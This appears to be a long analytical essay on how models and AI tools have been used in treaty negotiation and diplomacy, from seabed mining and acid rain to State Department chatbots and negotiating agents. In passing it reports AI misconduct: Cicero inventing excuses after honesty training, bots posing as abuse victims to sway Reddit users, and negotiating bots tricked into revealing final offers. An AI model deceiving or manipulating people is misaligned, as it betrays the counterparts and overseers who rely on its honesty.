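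According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025), many members of the International Seabed Authority's council were seriously concerned about a plan by TMC USA, the American subsidiary of a mining company, to seek permission from the US government instead of the authority. A year later, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reported that members were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. A payment model can estimate what a company would owe under those rules, but its estimate doesn't give the company a reason to accept the authority's jurisdiction.

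### Why negotiators use models, or leave them alone

In *The computer as mediator* (1982), James Sebenius, who had advised the American delegation at the Law of the Sea talks, compared four complex policy negotiations in which models had played a part. He found that a model that seemed independent and credible could do some of a mediator's work, such as helping the parties learn, shaping the agenda and suggesting joint gains. It could also let a negotiator change position without appearing to give in to an opponent, as the Indian delegate did over the initial fee. But Sebenius warned that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash. The American rejection of the seabed terms fits that warning closely.

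These cases can't show how often models help, because Sebenius chose negotiations in which somebody had used one. Nyhart and Samarasan describe a case where models were available but essentially nobody used them. Two MIT students, Clements and Sossen, interviewed people who had negotiated a plan for monitoring oil and gas exploration on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. The students had expected to find that the negotiators used existing models of oil production, pollution and fisheries. The negotiators said that the models were underdeveloped at the time and that they distrusted the data and the hidden assumptions. Many also didn't think of a computer as something a negotiator would use.

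*Negotiation as Discovery and Design* (Samarasan, 1990) gives three conditions for using a model productively: all the parties have to accept its use, they all have to understand it at some level, and they should feel that the process belongs to them. Delegates at the Law of the Sea talks accepted the MIT model, and the seminars helped them understand it. But they had not built it, so shared ownership may matter less than Samarasan suggests, or being able to ask for a calculation may be enough to create a sense of ownership.

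If one side brings its own model, the other may bring a rival one, and they end up arguing about software. Samarasan uses a borrowed phrase for this, "the battle of the printout". Technicians also commonly discuss the models among themselves and report back to the policymakers, who either accept the results without checking them or ignore any that don't suit them. Samarasan points out that technicians have their own interests, so having them work separately doesn't make the results neutral. He would rather negotiators build a simple model together and check its results against a more detailed one.

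Nyhart and Samarasan also describe a program called ONDINE, meant to help with interests rather than technical facts. Each party privately enters its reservation point, and the program reports to both whether a bargaining range exists, without revealing either number. In the invented fishing dispute, if the parties honestly entered 30,000 and 55,000 tonnes, the program would report that a range exists.

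But if the two states exaggerate, entering 45,000 and 40,000, the program will find no range. The negotiation scholar David Lax objected that users would try to work out how such a program reached its answers so they could bias them in their own favour. Game theorists had already proved for simplified cases that no procedure can guarantee both full honesty and an efficient deal. Nyhart and Samarasan replied that such programs might still be useful in negotiations too complicated to analyse by hand. That is plausible for a treaty with hundreds of clauses, but such treaties also give the parties more opportunities to hide what they want.

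### A canal, acid rain and the climate

In the 1970s, analysts helped American negotiators prepare for talks on the future of the Panama Canal by measuring how much each side valued the issues. They divided the talks into ten issues and had the American side spread 100 points over them, then estimate how Panama would spread its own 100. Howard Raiffa published the figures in *The Art and Science of Negotiation*. American defence rights were worth 22 points to the United States and an estimated 9 to Panama, while Panama's role in defending the canal was worth 2 to the United States and an estimated 13 to Panama. These differences suggested which concessions would matter little to the side making them and a lot to the side receiving them.

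The two governments signed treaties in 1977 that would transfer the canal to Panama. This outcome doesn't show how much the analysis helped, because no second American team negotiated without it. The points for Panama were also an American guess. The analysts had measured the preferences of negotiators, but not of the senators who had to approve the treaties. The Senate approved them by one vote more than the required two thirds, and only after adding a condition on the American right to use force to reopen the canal. That condition nearly led Panama to reject the deal.

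A model called RAINS dealt with the more technical problem of cutting Europe's sulphur emissions. Researchers built it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which countries on both sides of the Cold War had founded together. RAINS combined estimates of how much sulphur each European country emitted, where the wind carried it, how much acid the soils and lakes there could tolerate, and what it would cost to cut emissions. It could then search for the cheapest set of cuts that would protect the most sensitive places.

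In an invented example, two countries' emissions cause equal damage per tonne, but one country can cut a tonne for $200 and the other for $1,000. If each cuts 50 tonnes, the total cost is $60,000. If the first cuts all 100, it is $20,000. Under the cheaper plan, the countries still have to decide who pays the first country for the work, and an estimate of wind and soil doesn't determine that.

European states agreed in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions by a uniform 30 percent. In 1994 they signed a protocol with a different target for each country, based largely on analysis from the RAINS model. This is probably the clearest case of a model changing the form of a treaty. But several governments promised smaller cuts than the model's plan required, and emissions also fell for other reasons, such as the closure of old factories in eastern Europe, so the treaty's success does not show how well the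 model worked.

C-ROADS, a climate simulator from Climate Interactive and researchers at MIT, was built to run fast enough for delegates to try out proposals during a meeting. It adds up the emission cuts that countries have promised and estimates the resulting warming in about a second. Its developers report that American climate negotiators used it around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. Before the 2015 Paris summit, the developers used it to estimate that countries' promises so far would lead to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, well above the goal of 2°C.

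Everyone at the Paris talks could know that the promises were too small, but they still signed an agreement that let each country set its own target. There is better evidence that C-ROADS teaches people about the climate. In a study of more than 2,000 people who used it in mock climate talks, most learned something and became more motivated to act. However, most participants were students, who didn't have to defend policies such as a fuel tax at home.

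### Dividing the Spratly Islands by points

The political scientist Steven Brams proposed a tool that would go further and suggest a settlement. In the collection edited by Sisk, he explains a procedure called adjusted winner. Two parties each spread 100 points over the disputed issues, and each issue first goes to the party that gave it more points. The party with the higher total then hands issues over until the totals are equal. It starts with the issue where the ratio of its points to the other party's is smallest, and if handing over a whole issue would give the other party the higher total, the two divide that issue.

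Suppose countries A and B disagree about a port, an island and a fishing ground.

| Issue | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Port | 60 | 40 |
| Island | 25 | 20 |
| Fishing ground | 15 | 40 |

Country A first gets the port and the island, for 85 points, and country B gets the fishing ground, for 40. The ratio of A's points to B's is 1.5 for the port and 1.25 for the island, so A gives B the island, which has the lower ratio, to even out the totals. Each country now has 60 points. Neither would want to swap shares, and no other division would give one country more without giving the other less. Splitting every issue in half would have given each country 50.

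Brams says that a party can hardly exploit the procedure unless it knows exactly how the other will assign its points. If A knows this, it can gain a good deal by misreporting its values. For example, if A reports 42 points for the port, 22 for the island and 36 for the fishing ground, it still gets the port and the island at first. But the port now has the smaller ratio, so A hands over about 29 percent of it and keeps the island. A ends up with about 67 points by its true values, while B gets about 52. The result looks perfectly fair to B, since both countries have about 52 points according to what they reported.

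Lying is risky if A has guessed wrong. If B's points are really 45, 25 and 30, the same false report leaves A with the fishing ground and about 39 percent of the port, worth about 38 points to A, compared with about 57 if it had reported honestly. This risk gives some protection against cheating, but states spend heavily on finding out what their rivals want, and an AI system that was good at inferring preferences would weaken that protection further.

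Brams and David Denoon worked out how the procedure might apply to the Spratly Islands, more than 230 islands and reefs in the South China Sea. They divided the islands into five zones and treated the rival claimants from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as one party. Since they didn't know how either side would assign its points, they wrote three hypothetical allocations for China and two for ASEAN.

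The outcome depends heavily on these guesses. If China cares most about the zones nearest to it and ASEAN about the likely oil and gas further south, the procedure gives each side 80 points. If China also wants the oil and gas most, each gets only about 64. The invented points also can't show whether the claimants would accept the procedure. China would have to treat ASEAN's members as a bloc and assign points to territory it considers its own. Brams notes that no Chinese leader wants to be known for negotiating such territory away. Taiwan also claims the islands but would have no points of its own.

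No state is known to have used adjusted winner to settle a dispute. Brams and his colleagues applied it in retrospect to the Panama Canal talks and to the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. In both cases it would have produced a settlement much like the real one, worth 66 points to each side. Brams suggests that the procedure might have brought agreement a year or more sooner. The match is encouraging, but the points for Panama came from the American side, and Brams and a colleague assigned those for Camp David from memoirs and reports written after the deal. The main difficulty would have been getting governments to reveal such points before they had agreed.

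### An electronic mediator

Other researchers have tried to help with the process of negotiating rather than the terms. In 2004 Daniel Druckman, James Druckman and Tatsushi Arai published three experiments with an electronic mediator, a web-based program that told negotiators whether they were moving towards agreement, identified likely sources of trouble, and offered advice based on negotiation research. Volunteers negotiated seven issues as the two sides in a conflict much like the one between the United States and Iraq before the 2003 war. Those who could consult the program reached more agreements than those who could not.

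This is experimental evidence, which the case histories can't provide, that a computer can help with more than technical facts. But the players didn't answer to a cabinet or parliament, and somebody else had already defined the seven issues. They could also take the advice without wondering who had written the program, while a government would certainly wonder and would hesitate to tell an online mediator what it was prepared to give up.

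The tools that helped real negotiators most supplied a fact that both sides needed and neither could easily distort, such as the rate of return on a mine or the path of sulphur across a border. Tools that required information about what a government wanted had to rely on guesses or on the government's honesty, and none could secure the votes in a parliament. A game-trained agent would add little to the factual calculations, which depend on engineering and chemistry rather than bargaining skill. It might be better than these older programs at guessing what the other side wants, but a delegation would have little reason to share that guess with its opponents, and they would have even less reason to trust it.

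## How foreign ministries use AI in negotiation, and what limits it

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for economic cooperation with other countries, told journalists that AI helps in preparing for international talks. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported his remarks in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). Dmitriev said a negotiator can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position better and with stronger arguments. He thought Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but added that people must always check the output.

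The MIT model of a seabed mine was for every delegation, whereas Dmitriev described an adviser for one side. Writing a draft that better reflects one side's position is easy, but the other side may refuse it. In the invented fishing dispute, a draft that gives the first state 60,000 tonnes reflects its position better than one that gives it 50,000, but the second state would refuse because it will concede at most 55,000. A useful adviser would also have to estimate what the other government could sign.

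Dmitriev named no talks in which he had used AI this way, so his statement is better evidence of what a senior envoy considers normal than of the Russian foreign ministry's practice. It is also unclear which model he meant. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) notes that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, an American chatbot.

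### Tools in daily use

The US State Department has given its own chatbot, StateChat, to most of its staff. According to MeriTalk, StateChat launched in 2024 and by June 2026 had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98 percent of American diplomatic posts. Much of the work it speeds up is research and drafting. In 2023, staff produced an average of 6,300 cables (the formal reports that diplomats send home) a day.

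The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that users save an average of two hours a week. The fund invested $18.2 million in the department's AI tools, so it has a reason to present them well, and its figures are hard to reconcile. If all 62,000 employees saved two hours, the total would be 124,000 hours a week, but the fund attributes 20,000 to the main uses. It projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for 2026, or a little under 40,000 a week. Perhaps many employees use the chatbot only occasionally.

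Some diplomats use AI for more than drafting. In *Leading from the Edge*, Kruchoski, who spent 16 years at the State Department, describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, pull together cables on it and draft recommendations. The work took an afternoon instead of several days. He also describes a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. Staff bound for several embassies already use one of the tools, a briefing companion. But he notes that none of this is for high-stakes use.

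The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) sets a clearer limit on AI. In September 2025 a minister, Seema Malhotra, told Parliament that the office's uses of AI included translation, document classification and data analysis (Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025)). In April 2026 she added research and filling in standard templates, but said that staff do not use AI to draft policy advice (Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026)). A negotiator's instructions are very close to policy advice, so the British rule seems to exclude most of what Dmitriev recommended. One FCDO tool sorts correspondence and looks up earlier replies, but according to the FCDO's official record, employees still prepare and sign off every response.

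### Prototypes and plans

The Futures Lab at CSIS, the think tank that tested models' crisis decisions, also works directly on negotiation. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's AI office was funding the lab's experiments, and that researchers in the field were testing whether AI could help write peace agreements and monitor ceasefires. The lab's Strategic Headwinds program is meant to help shape talks to end the war in Ukraine. The researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's demands, and use it to look for areas of agreement.

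Like the earlier program ONDINE, it may miss a bargaining range if both sides have exaggerated their demands. It may also find overlap in wording that the two sides interpret differently. It could still save a mediator time by showing how earlier treaties handled a similar problem, such as who monitors a ceasefire line. No delegation is known to have relied on it in the actual talks.

*Negot[AI]tor*, from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, describes a smaller prototype that suggests strategies for current problems. It draws on the association's interviews with retired diplomats and on the State Department's published historical documents. The prototype won a State Department training centre's 2025 competition and is still in testing.

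Harvard's Belfer Center is building a broader set of tools in a project called MOVE 37. At the panel that Digital Watch summarised, Charlie Posniak, one of the project's researchers, described software to research a topic, transcribe and translate talks as they happen, track each party's position and try out strategies. He warned against simply asking a language model, and wants to combine such models with game theory and decision analysis. The project is presumably named after a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but its researchers are not proposing to send a game-playing agent into talks.

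Other projects are further from use. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam’s foreign ministry sets sights on digital ministry, diplomats* (2026) reports a plan for a "Digital Ministry of Foreign Affairs", which is not yet a negotiating tool. According to Michigan Public, the UK was working on AI to plan negotiation scenarios. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) proposes that American diplomats practise against a "virtual twin" of the person they are about to meet. Slunkin, a former diplomat, expects negotiation to be the hardest part of the job to hand over entirely to AI, because it also involves talks with one's own side.

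As far as is known, nobody has trained any of these tools on strategy games. Most of them connect a general language model to documents, so even a tool that worked well would be evidence that reading documents helps, and only weak evidence about skills learned from games.

### Mediators and the United Nations

At the United Nations climate campus in Bonn in July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries used AI in a live session to organise their priorities and identify common ground. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) presents this as a way to speed up agreement. Small delegations that cannot attend every meeting might gain a lot from this use of AI. But these countries were working out a shared position, which is easier than bargaining with opponents because the participants have less reason to mislead each other.

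Mediators in wars face harder conditions. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The participants said the greatest pressure comes from the number of armed groups and other parties involved and from fragmented information about them. Their main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. Atalan and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios.

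Local peacemakers increasingly ask ordinary chatbots for advice, according to the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation in Spain. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that six of these chatbots averaged 37.1 out of 100 on three scenarios from the organisation's work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The average was 26.7 a year earlier. ChatGPT did best with 47.0, still below the pass mark of 50.

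If scores kept rising by ten points a year, the average would reach the pass mark before the end of 2027. But IFIT chose that mark and the ten criteria, and its tests grade the advice without checking whether anyone who followed it got a better settlement. IFIT also urges developers to improve their chatbots' standing instructions, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from how the models are set up rather than from their capabilities.

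### Has an AI bargained for a state?

No AI system is publicly known to have made offers or accepted terms on behalf of a state. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Michigan Public that AIs might eventually open a negotiation and leave the final pieces to people.

The technology already exists. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. A ministry could set up a similar agent in an afternoon. A secret trial is possible, and two governments that let their AI assistants exchange drafts might not think of it as AI bargaining.

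### What negotiators say about the tools

Negotiators and researchers have begun to compare their experiences. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Negotiation Forum* announced an online conference for January 2026, organised with Harvard University, the Canadian group Frontline Associates and others, to map what exists and identify its risks. The forum opened a 30-question survey in October for its second meeting, in January 2027. Its organisers ask what will happen to human judgement and negotiating experience once AI is part of everyday practice.

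Tono Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who works on AI, also warns in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that diplomats who depend on AI may lose the ability to write and think under pressure, and that delegations with similar tools may start to think alike. He is still enthusiastic about AI, but says diplomats mostly use it passively. They paste in a draft resolution and ask for a summary, when it could follow six committees at once and report which delegations had changed their language.

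Public servants in general are optimistic too. Robyn Scott, who runs the training company Apolitical, described a survey of 5,000 of them to the panel that Digital Watch summarised. More than 90 percent saw huge possibilities for AI in the public sector, but only 26 percent said they understood their own country's ethical rules for it. Few of these people negotiate treaties, so their optimism is weak evidence about AI in diplomatic bargaining.

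### Practical limits

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, certain office holders, such as a head of government or foreign minister, can bind a state, as can a person with a document called full powers. If somebody without this authority agrees to a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. If an AI agent accepted a fishing quota, its government would therefore not be bound until a minister confirmed the deal. The law still allows an agent to bargain and a minister to sign the result. But Pérez-Hernández points out that diplomats put their names on the cables they send, and that institutions must decide who is responsible when AI-assisted work turns out to be wrong. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but governments would still have to make that decision.

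Keeping an agent's instructions secret is partly a technical problem, because the agent needs to know them to bargain well and the other side can try to extract them. MIT Sloan lists gullibility among the lessons of a 2025 summit on AI and negotiation, because some bots could be tricked into revealing their final offers early. In the fishing dispute, an agent that revealed its government would accept 30,000 tonnes could expect an offer barely above that. Better models should be harder to trick. A designer could also keep the limit in separate software that blocks any worse deal, but the agent would then have to plan its concessions without knowing where they must end.

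Ministries also have to control which systems officials use for secret information. Kruchoski thinks the main security risk comes from staff who use consumer accounts on personal devices because the official tools don't meet their needs. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) proposes separate classified and unclassified AI systems, with public material copied into the classified one. In important talks, the information that matters most is a government's real limits, which are usually secret. Separate networks and security rules would keep those limits from an assistant approved only for unclassified work, however capable its model.

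The records an AI could learn from are scarce and one-sided. The association's negotiation tool, for example, can show only what the American delegation thought the other side wanted. Andrew Reddie, who also studies AI in wargames, told Michigan Public that America's adversaries have a significant advantage because the United States publishes so much and they do not. A rival could therefore train an AI to imitate American negotiators better than the United States could train one to imitate the rival's.

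General ignorance is easier to fix than a lack of access to closed archives, whose contents no amount of training can reveal. When the CSIS lab asked a model about "deterrence in the Arctic", it took deterrence to mean law enforcement and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Models have improved greatly since then, and training on treaties and cables should remove most such mistakes. Gabriela Ramos said at the Belfer panel that models can misread negotiators from cultures poorly represented in their data, and wider training in other languages should help with that too.

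Even complete archives would contain few comparable outcomes. Slunkin imagines an American negotiator getting advice from a future model that mentioning a 1963 treaty, along with an offer on oil and prisoners, "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent". If that means a rise from 50 to 67 percent, researchers would need about 130 comparable negotiations with the move and 130 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No ministry has such a set. The figure could come from thousands of simulated talks, but it would then describe the simulation. A better model might learn more from each case, but there would still be too few cases to check its advice against. Ministries would also have to agree on what counts as success when a treaty has many parties, which Posniak called one of the main difficulties.

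Pressure makes errors more dangerous because officials have less time to find them. Slunkin opens with an invented 2028 crisis in which Chinese ships blockade a Philippine supply vessel. An AI platform detects within minutes that Chinese state media haven't reported the incident, which leaves time for a quiet settlement. If the platform had missed one broadcast, the secretary of state would have planned to let the Chinese government back down quietly when it had already committed itself in public. An expert interviewed in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warns that AI's authoritative tone may lead arms-control diplomats to overestimate how accurate their information is.

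More accurate models will make fewer such errors, but people may also check them less. Scott described users who stop paying attention once a system is usually right. Communications officers writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) advise colleagues to learn AI's limits during routine work rather than in a crisis or under a deadline. A ministry can also require a second person to check any fact on which a decision depends, though it may not have time to do so.

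Opponents can also feed the system false signals. Slunkin cites a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which tested ten leading AI tools on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. The tools repeated the claims 33 percent of the time, though this rate applies only to claims the network had spread, not to the tools' answers in general. A government could use the same method before trade talks by flooding the web with articles suggesting that its farmers would never accept lower tariffs. A program that estimates positions from the news might then overestimate the government's resistance to tariff cuts.

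Better models and better source checks should catch many fake websites. A real minister's bluff at a press conference will be harder to detect, because the source is genuine and only the intention is hidden. A counterpart who learned how the program weighs statements could also tailor statements to exploit that. The agent DORA had a similar weakness in the game Diplomacy, where an opponent trained only to beat it won most of their games.

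Personal trust may be the hardest thing for AI to replace. Warmth proved useful even between bots, according to MIT Sloan's account of the summit, so a model can probably learn a pleasant manner. But negotiators also trust each other with information. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Chancellor Schmidt privately wanted the economic stimulus that he appeared to resist. A German official might have hinted at this to an old acquaintance in another delegation, but would be unlikely to type it into a system that stores every word for a foreign government.

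Diplomats also hear things that nobody has written down. One who served in Britain before Brexit recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that many people complained about the effects of European migration, which the London press rarely reflected. A model given only press coverage would probably have underestimated this concern. Still, trust between people is hard to maintain when diplomats typically move to a new post every three or four years. Pérez-Hernández suggests that an AI assistant could keep a record of a country's past positions for their successors.

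### Effects nobody has measured

No published study shows that any of these tools has changed the terms of an international agreement or made one more likely. The State Department counts users and hours saved. The British Foreign Office commissioned K4DD's *Exploring the Utility of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Tools* (2026), a pilot study of using AI to write rapid evidence summaries. These are reasonable things to measure, but faster briefings do not necessarily lead to better deals. According to Scott, governments rarely evaluate their AI pilots systematically.

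Tax treaties would be a good place to start testing whether AI advice helps negotiators. States have signed more than 3,000 treaties to prevent double taxation, most of them based on similar templates, so the results are easier to compare than those of peace talks. Several finance and foreign ministries could give an AI adviser to randomly chosen negotiating teams and have every team write down its aims in advance. Tax lawyers who didn't know which teams had used AI would then judge how far each treaty met the team's aims. Even with several governments taking part, the trial would take years because each one negotiates too few treaties.

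## Would negotiating agents intensify competition between states?

In 2022, van der Weij worried that geopolitical pressure to advance agents like Cicero would be bad. The full argument consists of four linked claims: governments believe that negotiating agents work, they invest in them to avoid falling behind, a state with a better agent then gains at other states' expense, and this makes rivalry or war worse.

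States could start a race to build negotiating agents even if skill learned in games transfers poorly to diplomacy, because they only need to believe the agents work and invest in them. A state can gain at others' expense only if its agent bargains better.

### How a race could start

In an invented example, two rival ministries each consider building an agent for $20 million. Both believe that a ministry with the only agent would win $50 million from the other, and that if both had one, the advantages would cancel out. Each therefore expects building to reduce its loss from $50 million to $20 million if the rival builds, and to bring a net gain of $30 million if the rival doesn't. Both build, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if neither had. Even a sceptical ministry would build if it thought the agents had more than a 40 percent chance of working, because 40 percent of $50 million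 is the $20 million cost. If the agents turn out to be useless, the ministries lose what they spent, but the race does little further harm unless officials follow the agents' bad advice.

Some officials and advisers talk about AI in diplomacy as a competition between states. In his December 2025 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Slunkin warns that AI will reduce the influence of any foreign service that lags behind. He wants the State Department to work with technology companies on the world's most sophisticated negotiation models, open a laboratory to tune them on treaties, cables and foreign leaders' rhetoric, and base promotions partly on how well diplomats use AI. Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said in Singapore in July 2025 that without investment in a technological edge "our influence will inevitably decline" (*Foreign Secretary Speech*). John Ratcliffe, Donald Trump's choice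 to lead the CIA, told senators that whoever wins the race in emerging technologies "will dominate the world of tomorrow", according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Dmitriev similarly hopes that Russian models will help prepare a geopolitical breakthrough, ПРАЙМ reported.

These statements show that people in several capitals believe there is a competition, but not that AI has changed who wins a negotiation. All four speakers also had a policy, budget or national industry to promote. The evidence behind the belief can also be thin. Slunkin reports that a company's simulated societies reproduced real outcomes in Northern Ireland and South Sudan with more than 95 percent accuracy, but he doesn't say which outcomes.

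Evidence of investment in negotiating agents is weaker still. Lammy mentioned £290 million, but that is for reforming the whole Foreign Office. He also said no country except the United States and China has the scale to build everything it needs, and asked partners such as Singapore to share tools. If others agree, competition may be more between groups of allies than between individual foreign ministries.

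A race for the best model might also be misguided. In a study group summarised in the Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued that the states that win military competitions are often those that adopt a technology best, rather than those that invent it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the United States used carriers to greater effect in the Second World War. The same may be true of diplomacy, but a government can count its rival's AI contracts more easily than it can find out whether the rival's diplomats use the tools well, so it could easily overestimate how far behind it is.

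### Does a better agent take from the others?

The best evidence comes from markets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. The researchers ran four copies of the market, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

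A government with a weaker agent might likewise lose without noticing. That would be unfair, but it weakens the argument that such losses would make rivalry worse, because a government that doesn't know it is losing has no new grievance. The Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person than the Haiku agents, and a voluntary deal usually benefits both sides.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers when they haggled over consumer goods. But the experiment was constant-sum, so every gain had to come from the other side. When the seller was GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst buyers' discounts was only 2.6 percent.

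Liang and Xu (2026) found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that an agent's ability to create value differs from its ability to capture it. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew the expected demand. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the developers' strongest models achieved 98.9 percent of the greatest possible joint profit, and their weakest achieved 91.0 percent. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

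How the profit was split depended less on how capable the model was. When top models from different developers bargained, switching which one was the seller shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the profit as a seller. The biggest influence was how patient the instructions said each side was, which explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced. A rival ministry could copy such an instruction in minutes, so the advantage probably wouldn't last. If both sides told their agents to be patient, the talks might just take longer.

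An agent that wins its state a larger share can still leave the other side better off if it also makes agreement more likely. In the invented fishing dispute described earlier, the first state needs at least 30,000 tonnes and the second will concede at most 55,000. Suppose 60 percent of talks succeed and each deal gives the first state 42,500 tonnes. Each side gains 12,500 tonnes per deal, or an average of 7,500 per negotiation. The first state then gets an agent that wins it 45,000 tonnes per deal but also finds workable terms more often, so 90 percent of talks succeed. Its average gain rises to 13,500 tonnes. The second state gains only 10,000 tonnes per deal, but its average gain also rises, to 9,000.

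Whether this makes rivalry worse depends on what the second state cares about. If it cares about its own catch, it should welcome its neighbour's new agent, but if it fears that the neighbour will spend the extra income on warships, it may object to the widening gap. The first attitude seems more likely in ordinary trade and fisheries talks, while the second could easily dominate in arms control.

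### Small delegations and large ones

Large states can afford better models and more staff to run them, and have more intelligence to feed into them. Horowitz told the Belfer study group that many countries in the Global South worry about depending on foreign AI and are building their own data centres. A small state that negotiates with the United States or China through a model developed in that country would have reason to worry, since the developer may be subject to the other side's laws.

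But small delegations may also have the most to gain. UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, reports that attendance at the yearly United Nations climate conference grew from 30,372 delegates in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, while the number of official documents grew by 27 percent. A delegation of three can't read all those documents. BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact* describes NegotiateCOP, a tool that German ministries built to help small delegations analyse them. At the 2025 conference in Brazil, one of its developers said it should help "level the playing field", according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The hosts offered delegations a free chatbot that tracks texts and finds precedents, according to COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change*.

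Large delegations can use these tools too, but they gain less because they already have people to read the documents. In a hypothetical case, if a tool raises the share of relevant papers that a small delegation can study from 20 to 80 percent, and a large delegation's share from 90 to 100 percent, the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 20. Nobody seems to have measured whether small delegations that use such tools get more of what they want into the final text.

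RSIS's *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), by Asha Hemrajani, a fellow at a Singapore research institute, and Rick Tan, a lieutenant in Singapore's navy, makes the case for AI in the diplomacy of one small state. Singapore depends on good relations for trade and security, and it has long-running disputes with its neighbours over issues such as natural resources and borders. Hemrajani and Tan suggest that AI could model the consequences of different negotiating strategies in these disputes. They also describe a model for drafting peace agreements that was trained on data from strategy games, news analysis and past agreements. The model resembles the program from CSIS, but they don't name it or say whether the games improved its drafts. Even if their description is accurate, it shows only that somebody thought game data worth including, not that skills learned from the games transferred.

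Singapore's foreign minister has already built himself an assistant. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, Balakrishnan (2026) describes assembling it from existing software on a small hobby computer with eight gigabytes of memory, and says "the barriers have fallen." The assistant helps him look up facts and draft speeches in a month when he visits 12 countries, and he says he hasn't dared to switch it off.

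The costs of using AI have fallen for some diplomatic tasks. Balakrishnan gives his AI assistant only public material, which limits the damage if someone hacks it but also prevents it from advising on what Singapore would really accept in a negotiation. The assistant also relies on a commercial language model, and he thinks AI companies currently charge less than their services cost. Cheap tools will probably narrow the gap between large and small states in large multilateral talks, where most of the work is processing public documents. In talks between a large and a small state, where the main uncertainty is what the other government would secretly accept, the side with more spies and better records will probably keep its advantage.

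### Less time and less trust

Slunkin writes that the time diplomats have to assess a situation has shrunk from weeks and days to hours and sometimes minutes. This trend began before AI, and he expects AI to shorten reaction times further. If one government starts answering within ten minutes, its rival may feel it has to do the same. That could be dangerous, since a deadline seemed to make one cautious language model far more aggressive in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

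A fast draft doesn't have to lead to a fast reply, though. Suppose a government has eight hours to answer a protest note and its staff need six to prepare the facts, which leaves officials two hours to think. If an assistant prepares the facts in one hour, officials have seven. They lose this benefit only if the other side starts to expect answers sooner, and two governments could prevent that by agreeing on a minimum time for answering any ultimatum.

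Machine deception could do more lasting harm by making officials doubt genuine messages. Slunkin warns that a fake video or press release could damage trust between states or derail talks. He also describes how University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. The bots guessed each reader's age, gender and politics, and some posed as trauma counsellors or victims of abuse. They scored better at changing minds than nearly all the human commenters.

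More fake messages would matter little for boasts and threats that a state risks nothing by making, because other states already discount these. Fakes are a greater danger to messages that both sides want to believe, such as an explanation that a missile launch was an accident. Governments can protect some of these messages by delivering them through an ambassador or a secure line. But a secure line only confirms where a message came from, and the other side may still wonder whether a person meant it or an agent chose it for effect.

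*Automatic Diplomatic* (2023), an essay prompted partly by Cicero, suggests a remedy in which states agree on a mechanism that makes their agents act as they say they will, and let other states inspect it. Cryptographic methods might let inspectors verify claims about an agent without seeing its secret data. This would be hard to do well. Inspectors would need to know that the agent they approved is the one in the talks, and Cicero still invented excuses for its silences after Meta trained it to be honest. The mechanism also would not stop a minister from giving an honest agent false information.

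### Copies of rival leaders

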